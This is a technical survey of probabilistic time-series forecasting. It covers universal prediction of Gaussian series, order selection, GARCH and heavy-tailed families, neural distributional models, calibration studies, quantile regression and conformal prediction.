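Györfi and colleagues left open in 1998 whether one predictor could converge to the conditional mean with probability one for every stationary ergodic Gaussian series, and Györfi and Sancetta later devoted a paper to the question. Bailey and Ryabko's theorem rules out such a predictor for all stationary ergodic binary series, but its proof uses a series that is far from Gaussian. Only the mean of a Gaussian forecast depends on past values, so a predictor that learned the conditional mean would make it possible to estimate the whole distribution.

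The series Y(t) = Z(t) − Z(t−1) shows why the problem is hard even for a process with a very simple rule. The best forecast of the next value is −Z(t), so the forecaster has to recover the latest shock from the observed differences. Adding up the last k differences cancels everything in between:

Y(t) + Y(t−1) + … + Y(t−k+1) = Z(t) − Z(t−k).

The sum contains the latest shock and an old one that doesn't fade however many values we add. Forecasting with minus this sum gives an error variance of 2, no better than always forecasting 0. As the history grows, each best weight tends to −1, so the limiting rule is minus this sum. The series therefore has no infinite autoregression, that is, no rule that gives each value as a fixed weighted sum of all past values plus a new shock. *Reconciling the Gaussian and Whittle Likelihood* (2020) uses a spectral density bounded away from zero, the standard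 condition that guarantees such a rule, but the density of this series is zero at frequency 0.

The best weights on a finite window of k values shrink gradually towards the oldest value. The forecast is then −Z(t) plus the average of the last k + 1 shocks, and that average is nearly all of the approximation error. Györfi and Sancetta proved that the error does not tend to zero with probability one if k grows as ln n raised to a power below 1. For example, if k is the square root of ln n, a forecaster with a million observations uses three lags. The average of four shocks has a standard deviation of 0.5, so it is larger than 1 in absolute value on about one date in 22. Errors of this size become rarer as k grows, but they continue to occur.

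A slightly longer window makes the approximation error negligible for this series. With k equal to the square of ln n, the forecaster uses about 190 lags at a million observations, and the chance that the forecast is off by more than 0.5 is about four in a trillion. But k might grow too slowly for another series. Györfi and Sancetta proved that setting k to a power of ln n is enough if the squared partial autocorrelations beyond lag k add up to at most a constant times a negative power of k. Many series with long memory satisfy this, because their partial autocorrelations are at most c/j at lag j. If c is 0.4, cutting off the history after 100 lags raises the error variance by about 0.16 per cent. When Györfi and Sancetta wrote, nobody knew whether the bound c/j holds for every ergodic Gaussian series without a perfectly predictable part.

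They conjecture that every schedule for k fixed in advance fails on some stationary ergodic Gaussian series, and so does every rule that picks a single k from the data. They are more hopeful about combining many autoregressions. Bleakley and colleagues, in *Nonparametric sequential prediction of time series* (2008), fit one of each order and average their forecasts. Each autoregression's weight is proportional to its initial weight times exp(−S/√n), where S is its total squared error after n dates. If two orders start with equal weights and have average squared errors of 1.00 and 1.05 over 10,000 dates, their totals differ by 500, and the better one gets e⁵, or about 150, times the weight of the other.

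For every stationary ergodic Gaussian series with mean 0, the average squared distance between the combined forecast and the conditional mean tends to zero with probability one. Györfi and Sancetta guess, without proof, that the distance at each date also tends to zero, which would answer their question with a yes.

The question appears to be still open as of December 2026. The closest recent work, Chigansky and Kleptsyna's *Asymptotic analysis of the finite predictor for fractional Gaussian noise* (2025), derives the exact rates at which the partial autocorrelations and the excess error variance shrink for a class of long-memory processes that had resisted earlier methods. It assumes known autocovariances, so it covers the approximation error but not the estimation error.

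### Choosing the order

Least squares can't choose the number of lags by itself, because adding a lag never increases the squared error on the data used for the fit. The results for plug-in forecasts suggest a correction. With p lags and n outcomes, if the average squared error is about 1 − p/n times the shock variance on the record and about 1 + p/n times it on a new value, the forecaster can estimate the second error by multiplying the first by (n + p)/(n − p). Suppose that with 50 outcomes an AR(1) has an average squared error of 1.00 on the record and an AR(10) has 0.85. The corrected figures are 1.04 and 1.28, so the AR(1) should forecast better.

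The logarithm of (n + p)/(n − p) is about 2p/n. Adding 2p/n to the logarithm of the average squared error gives Akaike's information criterion (AIC), the most common rule for choosing the order. Sancetta uses the same formula for penalised autoregressions, with an effective number of coefficients that falls as the penalty rises.

AIC will add one particular useless lag about 16 per cent of the time, even in a long record. The Bayesian information criterion replaces AIC's penalty of 2 per parameter with ln n. With 100 observations, this reduces the rate to about 3 per cent, but the criterion misses more lags with small real effects. With either criterion, a forecaster who picks an order and then issues intervals as if it had been known in advance also leaves out the uncertainty about the order.

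### Differencing

Many economic series have no fixed level to return to. Forecasters often treat them like a random walk and model the changes X(t) − X(t−1) instead, which is called differencing.

It is often impossible to determine from the record whether the step is necessary. If the true coefficient is 0.95, an estimate from 100 observations has a standard error of about 0.03. A random walk of 100 steps also often produces an estimate of 0.95 or lower when the mean is estimated too. The two models differ little in their forecasts of the next value, but fifty steps ahead the standard deviation is 3.2 under the AR(1) with coefficient 0.95 and 7.1 under the random walk.

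Unnecessary differencing also makes a series harder to model. Differencing independent values produces the troublesome series Z(t) − Z(t−1). Differencing the running example produces a series whose spectral density is also zero at frequency 0, so an autoregression of the changes needs many lags, while the original series needed only one.

### Automatic discovery of kernels

A forecaster can put a prior on structures as well as parameters instead of choosing one structure. Saad and Walker do this for monthly economic series with a method called Seasonal AutoGP. It builds its models from four kernels, for constant levels, linear trends, smooth variation and repeating patterns. Adding two kernels superimposes their patterns, such as a seasonal cycle on a trend. Multiplying them lets one modulate the other, as in a seasonal cycle whose swings grow over time.

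A random grammar generates the candidates. It picks a single kernel with a probability above one half, and otherwise joins two smaller structures, each generated the same way. Simple structures therefore have more prior probability than complicated ones. For example, if the probability of picking a single kernel were 0.6, the prior would give 60 per cent to one-kernel structures and 14 per cent to two-kernel ones. The program then draws weighted samples of structures and parameters from the posterior. Each sample gives a normal forecast distribution. The final forecast is the weighted average of these distributions and need not be normal. Because the candidates include trends and growing cycles, the method does not require the series to be stationary.

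Saad and Walker compared Seasonal AutoGP with X-13ARIMA-SEATS, the seasonal adjustment program that many government agencies use. The default model in X-13 takes differences from the previous month and from the same month a year earlier, then fits two moving-average coefficients to the result. Across eight monthly American series, Seasonal AutoGP had lower point forecast errors over twelve months on six and lower interval errors on seven. The largest reductions in point forecast error were 33 per cent for core consumer prices and 24 per cent for retail sales. Eight series are a small sample, and many of them respond to the same business cycle.

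Their simulations imitate a record of airline passengers from 1949 to 1960, the data for which statisticians originally developed X-13's default model. Seasonal AutoGP had lower forecast errors at nearly all horizons and sample lengths, and usually better interval coverage. Recovering the seasonal pattern was harder. When the seasonal signal was of intermediate strength, X-13 was more accurate because it assumes a seasonal pattern from the start. In the longest samples, which contained enough data to identify the pattern, Seasonal AutoGP was more accurate at ten of the twelve horizons.

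## Parametric families for series that are not Gaussian

A Gaussian autoregression can be fitted to any numerical series, and it gives a normal forecast distribution whether or not the series is Gaussian. Even when the series isn't Gaussian, a model with enough lags, fitted to a long record of an ergodic series, correctly estimates the best linear forecast and its average squared error, because both depend only on the mean and the autocovariances. The rest of the forecast distribution may be wrong. The true conditional distribution may not be normal, and its spread, shape or even mean may depend on the history in ways that a linear model with constant variance can't capture.

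### The closest member of a wrong family

Maximum likelihood picks the member of a family with the lowest average log score on the record, even if no member of the family is right. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the amount by which a forecast's expected log score exceeds the minimum, tells us which member it picks. For a true density g and a forecast density f, the divergence is

∫ g(y) log( g(y) / f(y) ) dy.

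The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true density g to the model's density f is the average of log(g/f) over outcomes drawn from g. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. As the record grows, the fitted model approaches the member of the family with the smallest divergence, averaged over the histories that the series produces.

For a normal forecast with mean m and constant variance v, the expected log score is

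½ log(2πv) + E[(Y − m)²] / (2v).

Whatever the variance v is, the best linear rule for the mean m is the one with the lowest mean squared error, and the best v equals that error. *Discovering uncertainty* (2025), a paper on neural networks for modelling materials, also notes that maximising a Gaussian likelihood with constant variance is equivalent to least squares. The closest Gaussian model therefore has the best linear forecast and the right average error, but its conditional distribution may be far from the true one after a particular history.

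### A variance that depends on the past

Daily returns on shares are nearly uncorrelated, yet large moves tend to follow large moves. Robert Engle proposed a model for this in 1982, and Tim Bollerslev extended it in 1986 to the GARCH model (generalised autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity, the last word meaning a variance that changes). Each value is a standard normal shock multiplied by the square root of a variance h(t), which follows the rule

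h(t+1) = 0.05 + 0.20 X(t)² + 0.75 h(t).

Gneiting used the same three numbers, which come from a 1996 paper by Christoffersen and Diebold, to simulate an asset whose value is the square of this series.

The shock has mean 0 and is independent of the past, so the mean forecast is always 0. The product of two values at different times also has mean 0, so the series is uncorrelated and a linear method cannot improve on this forecast. The long-run variance is 0.05/(1 − 0.95) = 1. The closest Gaussian model with constant variance therefore forecasts a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 every day, and its 95 per cent interval is always ±1.96.

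Suppose the last variance was 1:

| Last value | Next variance | Correct 95% interval | Actual coverage of ±1.96 | Excess expected log score of the constant model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | ±1.75 | 97% | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1.00 | ±1.96 | 95% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.60 | ±3.16 | 78% | 0.32 |

The last column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence after each history. Over a long record the calm and turbulent days roughly offset each other, and the constant interval covers about 95 per cent of outcomes. Checking only the overall coverage would therefore not reveal the problem with the constant interval. Comparing point forecasts would not reveal it either, because the best forecast of the mean is 0 under both models. The dependence does appear in the squared values, which have a correlation of 0.42 from one day to the next.

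The forecaster estimates the three numbers by maximum likelihood, computing each day's variance from the previous one and summing the log scores. At longer horizons, the expected variance moves back towards 1, closing 5 per cent of the gap each day, so half of the excess after a turbulent day is gone in about two weeks. The distribution two or more days ahead is not normal, because the variance on the last day depends on shocks that have not happened yet, so forecasters usually simulate the distribution.

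*Foundation or Formula?* included an AR(1) with GARCH errors among its simulated series. The researchers predicted beforehand that the classical methods would tie with Google's TimesFM-3 on the mean but produce intervals that were too narrow. The methods did tie on the mean, but only AutoARIMA, whose intervals assume a constant variance, covered too few outcomes. A method without a volatility model therefore does not always cover too few outcomes on average.

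### Heavier tails

The shocks may also take extreme values more often than a normal distribution implies. A common remedy is the Student t family, which has an extra parameter, the degrees of freedom. The tails are heavy when this parameter is small, and the distribution approaches the normal as it grows.

Suppose the innovations follow a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom, rescaled to variance 1. The closest normal distribution also has variance 1. Its 95 per cent interval covers 94.7 per cent of outcomes, but its 80 per cent interval is too wide and covers 84 per cent, because a heavy-tailed distribution with the same variance has more of its probability near the centre. The normal forecast also understates the probability of extreme outcomes. An outcome more than four standard deviations from the mean has a probability of one in 280, but the normal forecast puts it at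 one in 16,000.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence in this example is only 0.05, so a model can be close to the truth on average and still understate the probability of a disaster by a factor of more than fifty.

The choice of family also affects the estimated mean. In a Gaussian fit, an observation's pull on the mean grows in proportion to its distance from the mean. In a Student t fit, that pull is multiplied by a weight of (ν + 1)/(ν + z²), where ν is the degrees of freedom and z is the distance in units of the scale parameter. With ν = 5, the weight is 1.2 at the centre and 0.29 at four units, so one extreme observation moves the fitted mean much less than it would in a Gaussian fit.

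### Counts and bounded quantities

A normal distribution puts some probability below zero and some between whole numbers. This hardly matters for daily sales in the thousands, but it matters a great deal for a spare part that sells a few times a month. In one process from *Foundation or Formula?*, demand is zero with probability 0.7 and is otherwise 1 plus a Poisson-distributed count with mean 4, so nonzero demand averages 5.

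The closest normal distribution has mean 1.5 and variance 6.45. It gives a 28 per cent chance of negative demand, which is impossible. Its 80 per cent interval runs from −1.75 to 4.75 and contains 83 per cent of outcomes, so the coverage looks acceptable despite this flaw.

A family of count distributions avoids negative values but may still have the wrong shape. The negative binomial, the usual choice, gives zero a probability of only 52 per cent when its mean and variance match those of this process. It gives a demand of exactly one unit a probability of 18 per cent, when the true probability is about 0.5 per cent. In the study, negative binomial forecasts fitted to each series scored worse than the deciles of the past values. Those deciles had a scaled pinball loss of 0.28 to 0.31, compared with 0.34 to 0.38 for the classical methods with normal intervals. A model built for intermittent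 demand, which treats the occurrence of a demand and its size separately, did about as well as the deciles. The demands in this process are independent over time, so no forecaster could have a better guide than the past values.

For series with other ranges of values, Besher and colleagues list a truncated normal for wind speed and a normal censored at zero for quantities that are often exactly zero. They also list mixtures of beta distributions for wind power, which has an upper limit, and the von Mises distribution for directions, where 359 degrees is next to 1 degree.

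### Mixtures and regimes

A single normal distribution also fails when the outcome could fall in quite different ranges. Suppose an electricity price is normally distributed with mean 50 and standard deviation 5 on most days, but on the other 5 per cent a shortage makes it normal with mean 150 and standard deviation 30. A mixture distribution represents this as a weighted average of the two normal densities, with weights 0.95 and 0.05.

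The closest single normal distribution has mean 55 and standard deviation 23. Its 80 per cent interval is 25 to 85, which is about four times as wide as the correct one, 44 to 58, and contains 95 per cent of prices. Yet it puts the probability of a price above 125, as in a shortage, at about 0.1 per cent, when the true probability is 4 per cent.

Mixtures are harder to fit than single distributions. If one component centres on a single observation and its standard deviation shrinks towards zero, the likelihood grows without limit, so fitting requires a lower bound on the spread or some other restriction. Besher and colleagues note that this collapse makes training unstable. Mixtures of normals can also need many components. In a toy example from *Marginalization Consistent Probabilistic Forecasting of Irregular Time Series* (Yalavarthi, Scholz and colleagues, 2024), an ordinary mixture needed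 15 normal components to match a model that used four reshaped components.

A mixture with fixed weights gives the same forecast every day, even though a shortage may last for several days. A regime-switching model adds a hidden state that follows a Markov chain, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. If a shortage continues the next day with probability 0.6 and begins after an ordinary day with probability 0.021, the long-run share of shortages stays at 5 per cent. The chance of a price above 125 is then 48 per cent on the day after a price of 150, compared with 1.7 per cent on the day after one that was certainly ordinary.

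The forecaster observes only the price and has to infer the probability of each state by Bayes' rule. Suppose that yesterday was certainly ordinary and today's price is 70, which is four standard deviations above the ordinary mean and 2.7 below the shortage mean. Weighting the two densities by the states' prior probabilities, 0.979 and 0.021, gives a 23 per cent probability that a shortage has begun, and hence a 16 per cent probability of a shortage tomorrow.

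These models work only for regimes that recur. If the level of a series jumps once and stays there, a Gaussian model with constant variance treats the jump as a very large shock. *Foundation or Formula?* includes a process whose level jumps by ten noise standard deviations 70 per cent of the way through the record. The jump inflated the estimated variance, so the nominal 80 per cent intervals of every classical method covered 96.6 to 99.9 per cent of later outcomes. TimesFM-3's intervals covered 83 to 89 per cent and were about half as wide.

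### When the mean is wrong too

In the GARCH example, the Gaussian model at least had the right mean. Györfi and colleagues give a series for which it does not:

X(n) = √|X(n−1)| + noise.

The mean of the next value is 1 after a 1 or a −1 and 0 after a 0, so no linear forecast can match all three means. With standard normal noise, the best linear forecast after a value of x is roughly 0.7 + 0.3x, by numerical approximation. This forecast is about correct after a 1, about 0.7 too high after a 0 and about 0.6 too low after a −1.

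The average squared error of the linear forecast is only about 5 per cent above the minimum, because the series is negative about one time in six and the line fits the positive values fairly well. Forecasters who see only the average error have little reason to suspect the model, and more data will not help, because the estimates converge to the wrong line. A family whose mean is a nonlinear function of the history can correct the error. If the forecaster knows the form of the function, a few parameters are enough; otherwise, a neural network is a common choice.

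### Neural networks that output parameters

DeepAR, which Salinas and colleagues published in 2020, is an influential early example. As Besher and colleagues describe, a recurrent neural network processes the series step by step and turns its internal state into the parameters of a distribution the user has chosen, such as a normal for real-valued data or a negative binomial for counts. Training maximises the likelihood of the observed values, typically over many related series at once. The function log(1 + eˣ) keeps the standard deviation positive.

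The network can make the mean and spread depend on the history in complicated ways, so it can approximate GARCH or the square-root series without being given the formula. Its one-step distribution still has to belong to the chosen family.

Recent models loosen that restriction by using mixtures. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TimeGMM*, describe a network that outputs the weights, means and standard deviations of several normal components for every future step in a single pass. Before the network sees a window of past values, the method subtracts the window's mean and divides by its standard deviation, then reverses this on the output. The researchers removed each part in turn on four data sets and measured the average CRPS:

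| Data | Full model | Without the mixture | Without the normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformers, first set | 0.238 | 0.241 | 0.274 |
| Electricity transformers, second set | 0.141 | 0.144 | 0.159 |
| Electricity transformers, third set | 0.168 | 0.168 | 0.204 |
| Weather | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.061 |

The mixture lowered the CRPS by 0.2 to 4.6 per cent, and the normalisation lowered it by 4 to 18 per cent. In these data, tracking changes in the level and scale of a series therefore mattered more than the shape of the distribution. But CRPS is insensitive to the tails, so the comparison may understate the value of the mixture for extreme events.

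Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) use two networks in *Parametric Prior Mapping Framework for Non-stationary Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*. The first outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, and the second reshapes random draws from that distribution into possible futures. The final distribution therefore need not belong to any named family. They report a CRPS up to 31 per cent lower than that of the next-best model.

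### How the likelihood can harm the mean

If the variance changes with the history, maximum likelihood is no longer equivalent to least squares. For one outcome y, the slope of the log score with respect to the forecast mean m is (m − y)/v, where v is the predicted variance. Each error is therefore weighted by 1/v.

This weighting is sensible when v is the true variance, because noisier outcomes carry less information about the mean. But a network may also predict a high variance where it has not yet learned the mean, which reduces the weight on the errors that training should correct.

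In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) trained networks to fit a simple curve, 0.4 sin(2πx), with noise of standard deviation 0.01. A network trained on squared error reached the best possible fit in 100,000 updates, but one trained with the Gaussian likelihood had still not fitted the whole curve after ten million. The second network first learned something close to a straight line and raised its predicted variance to match the errors. It then began to fit parts of the curve well and lowered their predicted variance. Those parts came to dominate the training, because a region with a predicted standard deviation of 0.3 has 1/900 of the weight of a region where it is 0.01.

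Their remedy multiplies each term by v^β but treats that factor as fixed when calculating the gradients, so each error in the mean gets weight v^(β−1). Setting β to 0 gives the ordinary likelihood, and setting it to 1 treats errors in the mean as least squares does. They found that 0.5 was generally the best compromise.

Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, did not generally see this optimisation problem in their experiments. Many existing methods performed well if the researchers continued training until the mean had settled and then corrected the predicted variances on held-out data. The correction needed held-out data because a large network can fit its training data perfectly, noise included, and the training likelihood then increases as the predicted variance approaches zero.

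Their own method trains the network on the mean alone, freezes it, and then fits a variance on held-out data with a simple linear function of the network's internal layers. On a data set of molecules, they compared it with joint training and with a constant variance:

| Predicted property | Mean absolute error: joint training | Mean absolute error: mean trained alone | Log score: joint training | Log score: constant variance | Log score: variance fitted afterwards |
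|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal energy at absolute zero | 5.89 | 5.64 | −2.93 | −2.85 | −3.46 |
| Free energy | 7.55 | 7.21 | −2.84 | −2.74 | −3.16 |
| Energy of the highest occupied orbital | 25.4 | 26.6 | −1.94 | −1.69 | −1.96 |

Lower is better in every column. For the first two properties, joint training gave a better log score than a constant variance but a worse point forecast. For the third, both were better, so training on the likelihood does not always make the mean less accurate. *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (2022) recommends checking for this problem by comparing any jointly trained model's mean with that of an otherwise similar network that predicts only the mean.

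Forecasting comparisons also find that the best distribution and the best point forecast can come from different models. In the benchmark results of Liu and colleagues, the model with the lowest CRPS also had the lowest absolute error in 25 of 28 combinations of data set and horizon. One exception was electricity use 336 steps ahead, where a rival model had a lower CRPS than TimeGMM (0.054 against 0.080) but a larger absolute error (0.107 against 0.100). Besher and colleagues tested many types of method and concluded that accuracy, calibration and sharpness can favour substantially different models.

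Some of these disagreements come from the choice of point forecast rather than the distribution. On intermittent demand in *Foundation or Formula?*, TimesFM-3 had a lower pinball loss than all the classical methods in the main comparison but a higher squared error at every record length. Its point forecast is its median, which is close to zero in a series that is mostly zeros. Using the average of its nine quantiles as the point forecast brought the squared error level with that of the best specialised methods without changing the forecast distribution.

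### How often parametric intervals contain the outcome

In 2002 Rob Hyndman and colleagues tested exponential smoothing models, which forecast from averages that give recent values more weight, on series from forecasting competitions. The nominal 95 per cent intervals contained only 71 to 87 per cent of the held-out values. In the M4 competition of 2018, which covered 100,000 series, the 95 per cent intervals of the two most accurate entries contained close to 95 per cent of the held-out values. The organisers knew of no earlier methods that had managed this.

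Recent studies find some prediction intervals too narrow and others too wide. *Foundation or Formula?* simulated 7,200 series, 200 for each combination of nine processes and four record lengths from 24 to 200 values, and checked 80 per cent intervals over the next 12 steps. AutoARIMA's intervals covered 79.4 per cent of outcomes overall. But in a typical combination of process and length, their coverage was 6.6 percentage points away from 80, compared with 10.1 points for automatic exponential smoothing and 4.7 for TimesFM-3. On average, the classical methods' intervals were too narrow with 24 values, where parameter error is largest, but covered at least 80 per cent of outcomes by 96 values.

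Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared five pretrained models with ARIMA and a neural network called N-BEATS, using about 450,000 forecasts on six real data sets, including blood glucose, crime reports and patent counts. They averaged over intervals at the 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent levels. On patents, every model's intervals were too narrow. On the other five data sets, ARIMA and N-BEATS consistently produced intervals that were too wide.

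In a separate experiment, they kept the body of each pretrained model and trained four different output layers on the same synthetic data, one each for a normal distribution, a Student t, a mixture and a set of quantiles. The normal layer gave intervals that were consistently too wide and was usually the worst calibrated, while the other three were nearly equal. This agrees with the calculation for the Student t, in which a normal distribution that matches the variance of heavy-tailed outcomes is too wide at central levels such as 80 per cent. A wrong family can't explain all the miscalibration, though, because ARIMA was also worse calibrated than the pretrained models on a simulated Gaussian AR(1), where its family contains the true process.

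*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tested 14 pretrained models on 55 real data sets without any further training. Five of them output the parameters of a mixture distribution. For each quantile from 10 to 90 per cent, the study compared the stated probability with the share of outcomes that fell below the quantile. The table gives the average gap in percentage points:

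| Type of output | All horizons pooled | Each horizon separately | Grouped by the predicted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture parameters (5 models) | 4.8–5.4 | 7.8–8.6 | 12.0–12.8 |
| Quantiles (5 models) | 5.0–7.4 | 8.0–10.1 | 11.6–12.5 |

The gaps grow from left to right because errors in opposite directions cancel when an evaluator pools different horizons or levels of the forecast. The parametric models did about as well as those that output quantiles directly. Moirai-Small, one of the mixture models, looked well calibrated on hourly air pollution by the usual measures, but when it predicted pollution peaks, 27 per cent of outcomes fell below its 10 per cent quantile.

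## Estimating the distribution without choosing a family

With more data, a model from the wrong parametric family converges to the closest member of that family and stays wrong. Forecasters can avoid this by not choosing a family, but they still see only one outcome after each history, so they need another source of repeated draws. The methods below differ mainly in the source they use.

### Pooling similar histories

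Nearest-neighbour and kernel methods assume that similar histories have similar conditional distributions. The outcomes that followed similar histories are then almost repeated draws from the distribution the forecaster wants. Nearest-neighbour methods give equal probability to the outcomes of the k closest histories. Kernel methods use every past outcome but give more weight to those with closer histories. If x is the current history, and xᵢ and yᵢ are a past history and its outcome, the kernel forecast in Pic and colleagues is

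F(z | x) = Σ K((x − xᵢ)/b) × 1{yᵢ ≤ z} / Σ K((x − xᵢ)/b).

K is a function that is largest near zero, and the bandwidth b sets how far away a history can be and still count. In the simplest version, K is 1 for inputs up to 1 and 0 for larger ones. The forecast is then the share of histories within b of the current one that had outcomes at or below z. If there are no such histories, the forecast uses all past outcomes.

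In the running example, X(t) = 0.8 X(t−1) + Z(t), suppose that the latest value is 2, the record has 1,000 values and b is 0.5. About 117 past values lie between 1.5 and 2.5, and the outcomes that followed them have a mean of 1.55 and a variance of 1.05, close to the true values of 1.6 and 1. If the latest value is 5 instead, only about three past values lie within 0.5 of it. A nearest-neighbour forecaster with k = 100 would have to include values as low as 2.1, and its forecast would centre on 2.3 instead of 4. These methods are therefore weakest after unusual histories. Weather forecasters use the nearest-neighbour version, which pools past days that resembled today, and call it the "analog ensemble".

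### Pooling past errors

Residual resampling assumes that a point forecaster's errors have the same distribution after every history. It adds each past error to the new point forecast. With a point forecast of 1.6 and 500 past errors, the probabilistic forecast is 500 equally likely values. The method pools errors across histories, as a Gaussian model can, but it doesn't assume they are normally distributed, so any skewness or heavy tails carry over to the forecast.

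To forecast several steps ahead, the forecaster can simulate a path by drawing a past error, adding it to the one-step forecast, treating the result as observed and repeating. Perez-Diaz and colleagues describe another version, which groups past errors by hour, weekday or number of steps ahead and adds them directly to a multi-step forecast. Taking all the errors for a path from a single past forecast preserves the correlation between steps, which is lost if the errors for different steps come from different past dates.

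Resampling has three weaknesses:

- Errors on the data used for fitting are too small, as in the earlier example with ten coefficients. Errors from dates that the model has not seen do not have this problem.
- A resampled error can't be larger than the largest one on record. If the errors are independent, the next one will exceed all of the last 100 with probability 1/101.
- If the spread depends on the history, as it does in GARCH models, the pooled errors show only the average spread. The forecaster can divide each error by the standard deviation estimated for its date, pool the ratios and multiply them by today's standard deviation.

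### Quantile regression

Quantile regression assumes that each conditional quantile is a function of the history from a class the forecaster picks, such as straight lines. A line is defined by two numbers that are the same for every history, so every outcome in the record helps estimate them. For each quantile level, the forecaster chooses the line with the lowest total pinball loss. In the running example, the true 0.9-quantile after a value of x is 0.8x + 1.28 and the true 0.1-quantile is 0.8x − 1.28, so straight lines are the right class. Since the lines for different levels can have different slopes, the method can also fit a series whose spread changes with the history.

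Quantile lines with different slopes must cross somewhere. Suppose the estimated 0.9-quantile is 1.28 + 0.84x and the estimated 0.95-quantile is 1.64 + 0.74x. They meet at x = 3.6. After a value of 5, the 0.9-quantile is 5.48 and the 0.95-quantile is 5.34, but a higher quantile can't be below a lower one. With 100 observations, a difference in slope of 0.1 is only about one standard error, so crossings are common after extreme values. The usual repair is to sort the quantiles after estimating them, which makes the forecast a valid distribution. Sorting never increases the average error of the quantiles. In this example, the true quantiles are 5.28 and 5.64, so sorting cuts the errors from 0.20 and 0.30 to 0.06 and 0.16.

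*Uncertainty Quantification in SVM prediction* (Anand, 2025) applies quantile regression to a fixed window of past values with support vector machines, which can fit curves as well as lines. Anand points out that the width of an interval depends on the pair of quantile levels chosen as its ends. If the conditional distribution is symmetric, the narrowest interval leaves equal probability in each tail. For the skewed gamma distribution with density y·exp(−y), the 80 per cent interval with equal tails runs from 0.53 to 3.89, while the narrowest runs from 0.17 to 3.08 and is 13 per cent shorter. A forecaster who does not know the shape of the distribution has to try several pairs of levels.

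The share of outcomes below a fitted quantile approaches the stated level as the record grows, but quantile regression does not guarantee how close the share will be for a record of a given length.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction does give such a guarantee. It assumes that the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. In the split version, which Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2002, the forecaster:

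1. fits any point forecaster to one part of the data;
2. computes its absolute errors on the rest, say 99 of them;
3. for a 95 per cent interval, takes the 95th smallest of those errors, q;
4. issues the interval from the point forecast minus q to the point forecast plus q.

If the data are exchangeable, the new absolute error is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks among itself and the 99 old errors, so the chance that it is no larger than the 95th smallest old error is 95 in 100. This holds however accurate the point forecaster is. If the cases were independent pairs with the same distributions as in the running example, a forecaster who used the true rule would get an interval of about ±1.96 and one who always forecast 0 would get about ±3.27, but both intervals would cover 95 per cent of outcomes.

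In 2019 Yaniv Romano and colleagues combined this idea with quantile regression. They measure how far each held-out outcome fell outside its estimated interval, counting the distance as negative if it fell inside. They then move both ends of the interval outward by the appropriate quantile of these distances. If the estimated interval is 0.5 to 2.6 and the correction is 0.2, the final interval is 0.3 to 2.8. Its width can vary with the history because the estimated quantiles do.

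**Time series.** Consecutive values of a series are not exchangeable, since shuffling them would destroy the dependence between them. The errors of a good forecaster may still be nearly exchangeable. A bigger problem is that the errors may change over time. If their standard deviation doubles, an interval of ±1.96 covers only 67 per cent of outcomes. Researchers have adapted the method in several ways:

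- If the forecaster has many similar series, such as the records of many patients, each whole series can count as one exchangeable unit.
- The forecaster can calibrate on only the most recent errors, dropping the oldest as new ones arrive. Coverage is then approximate, and it depends on the errors changing slowly.
- The forecaster can adjust the target after every outcome. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed this in 2021.

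In the method of Gibbs and Candès, a(t) is the miss rate that the forecaster aims for at date t, α is the desired miss rate, and miss(t) is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. The rule is

a(t+1) = a(t) + γ × (α − miss(t)).

With α = 0.2 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the target by 0.004, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.001. The target stays between −γ and 1 + γ because the interval becomes infinite and cannot miss if the target reaches 0, and becomes empty and must miss if it reaches 1. Summing the updates over 10,000 dates shows that the average miss rate must be between 18.4 and 21.6 per cent for any sequence of outcomes.

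Perez-Diaz and colleagues describe a way to build a band that should contain a whole path: divide the error at each step by the typical error at that step, take each path's largest scaled error, and use the quantile of these largest errors. They also point out that coverage is not the same as a probability forecast. An 80 per cent interval from 0.3 to 2.8 doesn't show how the other 20 per cent is split between the two sides, or how likely a value above 2 is.

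### Coverage after each history

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage on average over histories. In the running example, always issuing ±3.27 covers 95 per cent of outcomes in the long run but only 23 per cent of those that follow a 5. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical example in which a doctor's 95 per cent intervals can be wrong for every patient under 25 if they cover enough older patients to compensate.

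Could a method guarantee 95 per cent coverage after every history, without assumptions about the distribution? Vladimir Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that any such method must issue intervals of infinite expected length after almost every history that has zero probability of recurring. The reasoning resembles that of the earlier impossibility results:

1. Take any distribution and a small neighbourhood of histories with a total probability of one in a million. Inside it, replace the outcomes with draws spread evenly from −L to L, where L is huge.
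2. A record of 1,000 cases has a 99.9 per cent chance of containing nothing from the neighbourhood, so the method almost always issues the same interval there as it would have without the change.
3. That interval has to cover 95 per cent of the outcomes between −L and L, so its expected length must be nearly 2L.
4. L can be as large as we like, so the expected length has no limit.

Barber and colleagues then asked whether a weaker guarantee was possible, 95 per cent coverage within every group of histories that has a probability of at least δ. One way to get it is to widen the intervals for every history. If δ is 0.1 and a method misses at most 0.5 per cent of outcomes overall, it misses at most 5 per cent of any group that makes up a tenth of cases, even if all the misses fall in that group. For normal outcomes, this means intervals of ±2.81 standard deviations instead of ±1.96. Barber and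 colleagues proved that no distribution-free method can do essentially better.

More recent work limits which groups count. Lee and Ren compare several such targets:

- **Bins.** The forecaster divides the histories into a fixed set of groups, such as calm and turbulent periods, and calibrates separately within each. Every bin needs enough data of its own, since a 95 per cent interval requires at least 19 held-out errors.
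- **A perturbed history.** Coverage holds given a randomly shifted version of the current history, which amounts to an average over its neighbourhood.
- **Chosen functions.** Coverage holds on average under each of a set of weightings of the histories that the forecaster specifies in advance.

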